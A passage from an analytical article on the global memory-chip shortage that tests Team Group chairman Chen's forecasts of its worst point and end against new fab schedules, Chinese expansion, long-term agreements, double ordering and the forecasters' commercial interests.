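| Micron, Hiroshima, Japan | DRAM on newer processes | End of 2028 | 2029 |
| Micron, New York State | DRAM | 2030 | 2031 |

Samsung is the largest chipmaker but has the fewest clear dates. In November 2025 it planned to start another Pyeongtaek fab, P5, in 2028. If that plan still holds, P5 will probably not produce large volumes before 2029.

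Chipmakers seldom announce how many wafers a new fab will process or how many will go to HBM. M15X seems to be mainly for HBM. Micron says its American fabs will supply HBM, low-power DRAM and ordinary DDR memory, but doesn't say how much of each. The company tries to keep its share of the HBM market close to its share of all DRAM, which suggests it won't give most of the new wafers to HBM. Across the industry, TrendForce's *AI Wave & DRAM Deficits* (2026) forecasts that HBM will take a larger share of DRAM wafers in 2027 than in 2026.

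Lists of new capacity may include two other plants that won't make DRAM wafers. Micron's plant in Singapore, due to start in early 2027, and SK Hynix's in Indiana, which broke ground in August 2026, will package AI memory. Packaging plants let chipmakers turn more of their DRAM into HBM, so Micron's could slightly reduce the supply of conventional DRAM during the months Chen expects to be worst.

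High prices have sped up several of these projects, but only by a few months. In September 2025 Micron expected the first wafers from ID1 in the second half of 2027, and it now expects them around the middle of that year. In June it was about three months ahead of plan at Tongluo. These gains help, but the projects would need to move up by a year or more for supply to meet demand in 2027.

### Do the schedules fit Chen's dates?

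Before mid-2027, most of the extra output will come from M15X, Samsung's P4L and process upgrades. Much of it will go to HBM or servers, so supply for module makers could well get worse until then, as Chen predicts.

It is less clear why supply should improve straight afterward. TrendForce doesn't expect the new fabs to increase production meaningfully until the second half of 2027, or to add substantial output until 2028. A fab that starts its first wafers in July 2027 won't help buyers that month, because wafers take months to process and the first ones are mostly for testing.

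Supply also has to grow faster than demand before the shortage can ease. Customers had claimed more than 75% of Micron's 2027 output by the end of September, and most of the company's negotiations were about 2028. Chang, the head of Apacer, expects module makers to be short of chips throughout 2027. If he is right, a company like Team Group would notice little improvement in July.

The worst period therefore seems more likely to last until late 2027 or early 2028 than to end in June. Chen could still be right about June if PC and phone demand falls far enough, or if chipmakers send more DDR5 to module makers after they finish their largest server orders.

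The schedules fit his date for balance better. If Micron's ID1 and SK Hynix's first Yongin fab take about a year to build up volume, they will begin to matter around the middle of 2028. That is the earliest balance could come. It would come later if the market also needs Micron's ID2 and Hiroshima fabs, which will add little before 2029.

Micron's forecast makes balance in 2028 look unlikely. Its chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, expects demand to exceed supply in both 2027 and 2028, with supply tighter than in 2026, according to Slashdot's *Micron Projects Tightening RAM Shortages Through 2028 As It Generates Record Profit* (2026). If 2028 as a whole is tighter than 2026, the market could end the year in balance only if the shortage were very severe in the first half.

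NAND flash supply could catch up with demand much sooner. TrendForce expects supply to exceed demand sometime in 2027, as chipmakers start new fabs and make chips with more layers of memory cells. Micron, however, expects supply to stay tight in both 2027 and 2028, even as industry shipments of flash grow by around 25% a year. Flash prices fell in November, which fits TrendForce's forecast better than Micron's.

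### Team Group's new plant makes no chips

Team Group's plant in New Taipei City should add 50% more capacity for assembling modules, not for making chips. It is easy to mistake for one of the new fabs because Herbst mentions it next to Shih's estimate for them, right after the statement that new capacity will arrive slowly.

The site is also far too small for a large memory fab. It covers about 3,300 square meters, according to Han, while the existing site Micron bought in Tongluo has about 28,000.

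Team Group's new plant will not increase the world's supply of memory chips. If the company uses all the new capacity, it will need roughly 50% more chips and have to compete with other buyers for them. The plant is due to open in the second quarter of 2027, the last quarter of what Chen expects to be the worst period. It may therefore run below capacity at first, unless the company has stockpiled chips or signed customers who supply their own.

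### Can Chinese chipmakers fill the gap?

CXMT, with about 9% of world DRAM revenue, and YMTC, with 13% of NAND flash revenue, are expanding. At the end of 2025, CXMT applied to raise 29.5 billion yuan (about $4.2 billion) by selling shares in Shanghai, partly to upgrade its production lines. YMTC set up a company in September 2025 for a third phase of its site in Wuhan.

CXMT could help ease the shortage even with only 9% of DRAM revenue. If it also makes 9% of the world's DRAM bits, a 50% increase in its output would add 4.5% to world supply. TrendForce put the whole DRAM shortfall in 2026 at only 1–2%. CXMT's share of bits may be higher, since it sells little of the expensive HBM that raises its rivals' revenue.

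Nanya's president, Lee Pei-ying, said Chinese expansion had not greatly affected the market by October 2026. He told investors that chipmakers worldwide mostly plan capacity around long-term contracts, and that construction and late equipment limit how much supply anyone can add soon, 三立新聞網 reported. Lee has an interest in reassuring shareholders because Nanya's older types of DRAM compete with Chinese products, but Nanya would also be among the first to lose customers if cheap Chinese memory became widely available. Acer's chairman sees a larger effect on prices.

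Export controls slow Chinese chipmakers. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the supply of American equipment to Chinese fabs that make DRAM at 18 nanometers or finer, or NAND flash with 128 or more layers. In December 2022 it added YMTC to its Entity List, so suppliers need a license to sell American technology to the company. The Dutch government does not allow ASML to sell EUV machines to any Chinese chipmaker.

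CXMT can make DDR5 without EUV, but it needs more steps to print the finest patterns, which probably raises its costs and the number of faulty chips. HBM is even harder to make, so the export controls limit Chinese supply of HBM, the memory AI companies want most, more than they limit Chinese supply of ordinary PC memory.

Chinese chips can help foreign buyers indirectly. If a PC maker in China buys from CXMT instead of Samsung, Samsung has more DRAM for other buyers. But Chinese demand already exceeds what CXMT can supply, and Samsung may sell the freed DRAM to data centers. Chinese expansion could shorten the shortage by some months, especially for DDR4 and slower DDR5, but probably can't end it alone before 2028.

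### Why the end dates differ

Forecasts from spring 2026 ranged widely. In March, Counterpoint thought the shortage was unlikely to end before the second half of 2027, according to PC Gamer's *'There is no scenario where memory prices correct in the second half'*. In April, the brokerage site Longport reported that shortages and high prices could last until the end of 2028 or longer. The same month, TechInsights, in *The DRAM Supply Gap That Years of Spending Cannot Close* (2026), expected the shortage to last until at least late in the decade.

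The table shows later forecasts, with Shih's estimate for new fabs.

| Forecaster | Date in 2026 | Worst point or new supply | End of the DRAM shortage |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrendForce | 30 July | Larger gap in 2027, substantial new output in 2028 | No date |
| Micron | 30 September | 2027 and 2028 both tighter than 2026 | No end in sight |
| SK Hynix | 28 October | No worst point given | After 2030 |
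| Chen | 2 November | Worst from the fourth quarter of 2026 to mid-2027 | Second half of 2028 at the earliest |
| Willy Shih, Harvard Business School | Reported on 10 November | Volume from new fabs in late 2027 or 2028 | No date |

The forecast that the shortage would be worst in the first half of 2027 probably came from Team Group rather than TrendForce. In August, the summary at the top of 三立新聞網's item about Team Group's dividend attributed it to TrendForce, along with a forecast that the shortage might last until the end of 2027. But a photo caption in the same item attributed the first-half date to Team Group, and TrendForce did not name a worst half-year in what it published on 30 July.

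TrendForce does not clearly support Chen's forecast that the shortage will be worst in the first half of 2027. His company had already picked that period three months before he did. According to the caption, Team Group also expected the shortage to last beyond the end of 2027, so its forecast of when the shortage will end may have changed less by November than it seemed to.

SK Hynix's "until 2030" could mean that the shortage ends when 2030 begins, but Nam (2026) reported in *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil* that the company expects it to last through that year. In August, its chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, had said the shortage would last until the end of 2030, while conceding that nobody knows exactly, according to Borecraft's *SK hynix CEO says the memory shortage runs through the end of* (2026).

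Shih's estimate covers only factories. He and the chipmakers expect volume production from the new fabs at about the same time. He has warned that memory booms end once such supply arrives, while SK Hynix thinks demand will absorb it. The gap between the 2028 and 2030 estimates therefore comes mostly from different views of demand.

### What SK Hynix assumes about demand

SK Hynix expects capital spending by the world's cloud companies to grow by more than 60% in 2027, while TrendForce forecasts 50%. The four largest American cloud companies plan to spend up to $740 billion in 2026. A 60% increase from $740 billion would bring their spending to nearly $1.2 trillion.

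SK Hynix assumes that the market for AI data-center infrastructure will grow by 40% a year through 2030, which would make it almost four times as large as in 2026. If that happens, new fabs would have to keep up with much larger orders, and the shortage could plausibly last through 2030. But if growth stops in 2028, the fabs under construction could produce more than customers want.

Investors were already worried about a slowdown. At the end of October, SK Hynix's shares were just over 50% below their mid-year peak, even after jumping after record results, according to *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* (Ganglani, 2026). The Bank of Korea estimated that South Korean exports could fall as much as $100 billion short of earlier forecasts if big American technology companies cut infrastructure spending.

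Demand can also fall because buyers adapt to the shortage. TrendForce reported in August that Nvidia had decided to halve the low-power memory on its next Vera Rubin modules because it expected supplies to stay tight through 2027. For a rack with 21 terabytes of HBM and 50 terabytes of low-power DRAM, that would reduce the wafer area needed by about a fifth. Micron has noticed the same thing in servers generally, where shipments are growing strongly but memory per server is growing slightly more slowly than it had expected.

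Total demand may fall by less than these savings, because AI companies that switch to shorter HBM stacks use the memory they save to build more accelerators. Some buyers would presumably go back to using more memory once they could get it, so supply would take longer to catch up with demand.

The size of the gap depends on what counts as demand. Longport reported that supply would meet only about 60% of demand by the end of 2027. It also cited Counterpoint figures that imply a much smaller gap. Capacity needs to grow 12% a year in 2026 and 2027 but is growing about 7.5%, which would leave supply 8% short after two years. The 60% figure may include orders that buyers have inflated or would drop at higher prices.

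Even supply growth in 2026 is uncertain. By September, Micron had raised its estimate for the industry to around 25%, far above the 4% that Counterpoint measured for the third quarter. If Micron is right, the DRAM left for phones, PCs and other non-server uses stayed about level in 2026 instead of falling by roughly 18%.

A simple calculation shows how sensitive the shortage's end date is. Suppose demand in 2026 is 100 and supply is 98.5, in line with TrendForce's estimate. In 2027 demand grows 25%, about the rate SK Hynix expects, and supply grows 20%, so the shortfall increases to 5.4% of demand. In 2028 the new fabs raise supply by 30%. The 20% and 30% supply growth rates are assumptions.

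| Growth in demand in 2028 | Result in 2028 |
|---|---|
| 30% | 5.4% short |
| 25% | 1.7% short |
| 20% | 2.4% surplus |
| 10% | 11.8% surplus |

With the same factories, a difference of five percentage points in one year's demand growth determines whether there is a shortage in 2028. Chipmakers can predict when a fab will open to within a few months, but nobody can predict AI spending two years ahead as accurately.

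## Who disagrees, and does Team Group's own interest weaken the warning?

Chen's company earns more when memory prices rise, so his forecast deserves some suspicion. But its doubters usually have interests of their own, and several disagree with him less than you would think from the headlines. The best-known doubter, the chairman of the PC maker Acer, says ordinary memory is plentiful, which is probably true for a company with Acer's contracts.

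### Acer and Phison

On 19 September 2026, six weeks before the Team Group call, Acer's chairman, Jason Chen, said that DDR4 and ordinary DDR5 were in ample supply and that DDR4 was already getting cheaper, according to BusinessNext's *記憶體真的缺貨？陳俊聖：DDR4、一般DDR5很充裕，真正缺的是高階零組件* (2026). He said that only parts for the newest and most expensive PCs were short, and that Acer sells few of those PCs. He described a confused market in which some sellers quoted high prices while others hurried to sell cheaply. He reportedly found some suppliers' price increases hard to justify.

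Jason Chen expected component prices to ease by mid-2027 and PC prices to follow by the end of that year. He called it "impossible" for the shortage to last until 2030, according to TechRadar's *'It's impossible for the shortage to last until 2030'*. He reasoned that a fab takes 18 months to two years from groundbreaking to output, so fabs begun when the shortage started in late 2025 should be producing by around mid-2027. This timeline is too optimistic because two years from late 2025 is the end of 2027, and a fab needs several more quarters to reach large volumes.

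He also expected Acer's memory to cost less in 2027 than in 2026, according to 三立新聞網's *宏碁陳俊聖吐「記憶體沒很缺」！專家警告1事*. This forecast is bolder than it sounds, because Acer values its parts at a moving average. For example, if it holds 100 chips that cost $30 each and buys 50 more at $48, its average cost becomes $36. Any further purchase above $36 raises the average, even if the market price has stopped rising. Prices rose through most of 2026, so Acer's average can probably fall only if it buys memory well below late-2026 prices. DRAM won't be that cheap if TrendForce is right that its price will rise slowly, although cheaper flash would help.

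Acer is in a much better position than Team Group. Earlier in 2026 it could meet demand because of long-term supply agreements, according to DIGITIMES's *Acer sees CPU shortages worse than memory as 2H24 PC market weakens*. By September its stock of parts was also historically high. A company like that can wait when a seller asks too much. It may see plenty of memory on offer while a module maker can't get the chips its contracts promise.

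Acer also buys memory every quarter, so it benefits if suppliers believe prices are about to fall. But telling shoppers that PCs may be cheaper in late 2027 could reduce Acer's sales now, which suggests that Jason Chen believed what he said.

Natsu (2026) reported in *記憶體真的缺貨？宏碁董座曝市場真相* that Acer's chairman said DDR4 was in oversupply. Prices since then partly support him. By November, DDR4 sellers were cutting their spot prices, but the spot price of ordinary DDR5 had barely slipped.

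Pua Khein-Seng, the chief executive of Phison, answered on 24 September that only Acer wasn't suffering, according to the headline of NOWnews' *記憶體到底缺不缺？群聯潘董狠酸「只有宏碁不苦」* (2026). This partly concedes the point, since it accepts that Acer may have enough. Pua had made a fuller case in July, in TechNews' *潘健成示警：AI 需求呈幾何級爆發，記憶體產能面臨嚴重供不應求已成定局* (2026). He expected AI use to grow explosively over the next two years, far faster than chipmakers could build fabs.

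Phison designs the controller chips that manage flash drives and sells storage products made with other companies' NAND. It was trying to get a larger allocation in July, according to 三立新聞網's *AI改寫記憶體循環！與輝達合作 群聯潘健成給「定心丸」*. Pua also spent more than NT$130 million (about $4 million) of his own money on Phison shares in the first half of the year. The purchase suggests he believes his forecast, but it also gives him another reason to want investors to believe it.

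The two men were partly talking about different products. Jason Chen's remarks were mostly about DRAM for PCs, while Phison depends mainly on NAND. Pua argued in July that NAND was in a stronger position than general-purpose memory because cloud companies need it to run AI models reliably. NAND orders and prices have weakened since then, so he seems to have been too confident about his company's main product.

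### Does a price plateau contradict Chen?

Peter Shu's view is harder for Chen to dismiss, because Shu chairs another Taiwanese module maker, Transcend. In August he expected shortages and price rises to continue until the end of 2027, according to DIGITIMES's *創見束崇萬再獲台灣企業領袖100強 記憶體缺貨漲價延續2027年底* (2026). *Transcend warns memory shortage could extend through 2027* (Han, 2026) reported that suppliers had warned the company that supply could be even tighter in 2027 than in 2026. By November Shu expected prices to stay level in the short term, according to DIGITIMES's feature *記憶體價格高原期？* ("A plateau in memory prices?").

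Like Team Group, Transcend profits from rising prices, so Shu had little to gain by predicting that prices would stop rising. That makes his November view more credible than his August one, though it covers only the short term.

A plateau in prices would be consistent with Chen's claim that they won't fall in 2027, but a plateau across the whole market would conflict with the large quarterly rises he thought possible for some products. Steady prices also wouldn't show whether buyers can get chips, because chipmakers can ration supply without raising prices.

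The same feature reports that Arthur Chiao, chairman of the chipmaker Winbond, had urged restraint on prices and profits. He was advising the industry rather than making a forecast, and his company was doing very well. Winbond's average selling price roughly doubled in the second quarter of 2026, according to 理財周刊's *記憶體太貴逼AI業者省著用！DeepSeek把HBM需求砍至1/4 產業掀起「省記憶體革命」* (2026). Chiao may have been cautious because customers who redesign their products to use less memory may not change them back.

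In October 2025, before prices took off, Winbond's chairman denied that the boom was a "super cycle" and expected the market to rebalance within two to three years (NewMaxx, 2025, *Winbond chairman says memory supply-demand will rebalance in 2-3 years*). He seems to have underestimated the boom, given how far prices then rose. His timing, which implies a balance between October 2027 and October 2028, has held up better, since that range includes Chen's earliest date for balance, July 2028.

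### Do long-term agreements prevent a glut?

Willy Shih of Harvard Business School warned in Fortune in May 2026 that memory booms always end once new supply arrives. Herbst cited his argument alongside Chen's forecast. The two can be reconciled, because Shih expects volume production from the new fabs only in late 2027 or 2028, and Chen doesn't expect supply and demand to balance before the second half of 2028.

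However, prices could fall in late 2027, while the new fabs are still starting up, if enough buyers expect cheaper memory within six months. Those buyers would have no reason to stockpile and may use up old stock instead of ordering. Chen's claim about prices would then be wrong, even if he was right about when supply and demand would balance.

At least one memory seller, the Chinese company GigaDevice, warned its investors in July that prices were at historic highs and might drop considerably, according to DIGITIMES's *記憶體漲價恐見頂 兆易創新示警產品價已處於歷史高位* (2026). The notice may have been partly a legal precaution. GigaDevice is also best known for NOR flash, which mostly stores the code that starts a device, so its warning is weak evidence about DDR5.

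People who disagree with Shih usually argue that long-term agreements make this cycle different. Customers have paid deposits and promised to buy set amounts, so chipmakers can plan new fabs around those promises. This should prevent some overbuilding. But if customers end up needing fewer chips than they promised to buy, the agreements only determine who pays for the excess.

For example, suppose chipmakers produce 100 units, 60 of them under agreements, and buyers want exactly 100. Demand then falls 10%. Customers with agreements still take their 60 units, which leaves 40 on the open market and buyers for only 30. The 10% fall in total demand has left a quarter of the open market's chips unsold at the current price. If it is the customers with agreements who need less, they can resell what they don't use, and the result is similar.

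Long-term agreements protect chipmakers much better than module makers. Buyers without agreements suffer most of a shortage. In a glut, most of the surplus would end up on the open market, where Team Group buys its extra chips, and any stock it held would quickly lose value.

AI companies might also learn to use less memory. On 10 September the Chinese AI company DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash, which stores its context more compactly and needs a quarter of the HBM and an eighth of the SSD capacity of its predecessor, 理財周刊 reported. If every AI company made the same saving, AI use would have to grow fourfold before demand for HBM returned to its old level. That could happen, because cheaper models attract more use. One model is also limited evidence about the whole industry. But memory is now expensive enough that every AI company has a reason to try. Buyers of ordinary server modules were also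 moving toward smaller capacities by September, according to TrendForce data in the same article.

### How double ordering inflates demand

Double ordering means placing the same order with several suppliers and planning to cancel the extras. Suppose a maker of industrial computers needs 100 memory modules and doubts that any one supplier will deliver. It orders 100 from each of three module makers, which together see demand for 300. If each module maker then asks three chipmakers for enough chips to fill its order, the chipmakers together see demand for 900 modules' worth of chips. When the first 100 modules arrive, the customer cancels the other 200, and most of the demand the chipmakers saw disappears.

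Stockpiling has a similar effect without any duplicate orders. A PC maker that uses 100 units a quarter and keeps 50 in reserve might raise its reserve to 150 because it fears a shortage. It orders 200 units that quarter. When the fear passes and it cuts its reserve back to 50, it orders nothing for a quarter, even though it still uses 100 units.

Buyers have ordered early in this shortage. *Memory crunch accelerates notebook orders, reshapes 2026 demand* (NewMaxx, 2026) reports that in January 2026 PC brands were bringing forward laptop orders because prices were rising and supply was tight. This kept shipments high when they usually fall. Duplicate orders are harder to measure because each supplier sees only the orders it receives.

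Long-term agreements should discourage double ordering, at least where customers must pay for memory they don't take, as Micron's must. A module maker's customers probably make weaker commitments, so Team Group's orders may overstate demand more than Micron's do. Chen could honestly report more orders than he can fill, even if customers have placed some of the same orders with Kingston or Adata.

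### What the fall in chip stocks shows

The PHLX index of chip stocks lost a quarter of its value over October and November 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (December 2026). Reuters reported in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (November 2026) that investors were worried about the financing of AI projects and the returns on them. They also feared that the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data center construction.

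A fall in share prices doesn't show that anyone has canceled a memory order. Share prices depend on expected profits many years ahead, and the index also includes companies that design processors or make factory equipment. Memory shares could fall because investors expect a glut in 2029, even if every chip made in 2027 already has a buyer.

In a smaller example, shares in makers of older types of memory fell in July on worries about the memory cycle, cloud companies' cash flow and Chinese traders selling off their memory. Yet Morgan Stanley found that prices of DDR4 and older flash were still rising in the third quarter, according to TechNews' *結構性缺口仍支撐市場價格上揚，大摩不悲觀記憶體股價回落* (2026). DDR4 spot prices weakened in November, so the investors who sold in July may have been right but early.

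DRAM orders seem to have held up as share prices fell in the autumn, since North American cloud companies quickly took the supply that some Chinese companies had given up. Chinese companies did cut SSD orders, but the reported causes were unrelated to share prices.

Lower share prices could still reduce orders later. Some cloud companies already spend more than their operations bring in, and smaller AI companies depend even more on outside money, which is harder to raise when investors are nervous. A small cut in orders could be enough to cover the shortfall, which TrendForce put at 1–2% in 2026. Data centers take at least half of the world's DRAM bits, so a 10% cut in their orders would free at least 5% of supply.

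The stock analyst 周代運 advised investors to watch cloud companies' capital spending, HBM contract prices and memory companies' profit margins, and to sell heavily only if all three weakened, according to 三立新聞網's *股民聽到「記憶體不缺」嚇壞！專家曝「3指標轉弱」才危險*. Capital spending is probably the most useful of these for judging future orders, because suppliers often agree HBM prices a year ahead and margins reflect chips already sold.

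### What Team Group gains when prices rise

Team Group's gross margin rose to 49.3% in the third quarter from 42.8%, so it kept almost half of its revenue after paying for chips and production. Operating profit rose 46.8% to NT$4.51 billion, TechSpot reported, and net profit was 36% of the quarter's NT$10.14 billion revenue.

Most of that profit probably doesn't come from assembly. A module maker buys chips and sells them in finished modules weeks or months later, usually at a price that depends on what chips cost by then. The table shows a 16-gigabyte module with eight chips that the company bought for $40 each, or $320. The company charges 10% more than the chips would cost on the day of the sale. The example ignores all other costs.

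| Price per chip on the day of sale | Price of the module | Gross profit | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| $36 (down 10%) | $317 | −$3 | −1% |
| $40 (unchanged) | $352 | $32 | 9% |
| $48 (up 20%) | $422 | $102 | 24% |

The company does the same work in every row. To reach a gross margin of 49.3% with this markup, it would need chip prices to rise about 79% between purchase and sale. A company selling chips it had bought in early spring 2026 could have gained that much, because the industry's DRAM revenue grew 59.5% in the second quarter and 24.5% in the third, mostly from higher prices. Team Group may also have charged a larger markup because modules were scarce.

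High prices alone would not sustain such margins. If chip prices stay at $48 between purchase and sale, the company's margin in the example drops back to 9%. According to 三立新聞網's *漲價派對散場？記憶體族群大體檢* (2026), a Taiwanese brokerage thought at the end of November that module makers were running out of cheap stock. Even a plateau in prices would therefore hurt Team Group's profits, so Chen has a clear interest in persuading people that prices will keep rising.

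The size of that interest depends on how much inventory the company holds. Neither Herbst nor TechSpot gives its value, though it should appear in Team Group's quarterly balance sheet. The company's margin implies that the products it sold in the third quarter cost it about NT$5.1 billion. If it held 11 to 17 weeks' worth of inventory, as module makers did in 2024, that inventory would have cost roughly NT$4.4 billion to NT$6.7 billion ($134 million to $207 million). If it had already paid for a quarter's worth, a 10% rise in selling prices would add about NT$1 billion to pre-tax profit, and a 10% fall would reduce it by the same amount.

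A public warning can bring some of those sales forward. A customer who hears that money may not buy memory by spring has a reason to order in November and to argue less about the price. The warning also makes a plant that adds 50% to capacity look like a sensible investment. And if sales fall in early 2027 because the company can't get chips, Chen has already told investors why.

But Team Group is too small to have much effect on world prices. It has perhaps 2% of the module market, and module makers may use about a tenth of the world's DRAM, so it handles around 0.2% of that supply. It is also a buyer, and a rush of orders would raise the spot prices it pays. Admitting that its suppliers don't deliver what it orders is also unflattering for a growing company.

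### What Chen knows, and who agrees with him

Chen knows how many of the chips his company ordered have arrived, while outside forecasters have to ask. Chipmakers tend to cut supply to module makers before larger customers, so he is well placed to judge what small buyers will face over the next quarter or two. He has no such advantage in predicting AI spending or factory output in 2028.

Agreement among module makers supports the warning less than their number suggests, because Chen, Chang at Apacer and Shu in August all depended on the same few chipmakers for information. Those chipmakers were negotiating supply for 2027, and customers are more willing to sign if their supplier tells them next year will be tighter. Adata's chairman, Chen Li-bai, went further than any of them, with a claim that sounds more like salesmanship than a forecast. After 2030, he said, "let's discuss whether the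 AI bubble will occur in 2040 or 2050", according to HotHardware.

Companies whose interests differ from Team Group's also expect a long shortage, and their views count for more than Team Group's. Nvidia has to buy memory, and it reportedly halved the low-power memory on a coming product because it expected supplies to stay tight through 2027. A buyer wouldn't weaken its product to help memory sellers. Acer wants cheaper memory, but in September Jason Chen expected to raise PC prices by 5% to 20% in the fourth quarter and expected little relief before mid-2027. The brokerage that expected module makers' gains to fade also expected DRAM to remain tight in 2027, with smaller price increases each quarter. It rated the shares of Nanya, Winbond, Phison and Adata only neutral, so it had little reason to exaggerate the shortage.

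However, none of these three predicted that buyers with money would have to go without ordinary memory. The main support for that part of Chen's warning is Chang's forecast for module makers, and Chang's company, Apacer, earns its money the same way Team Group does.
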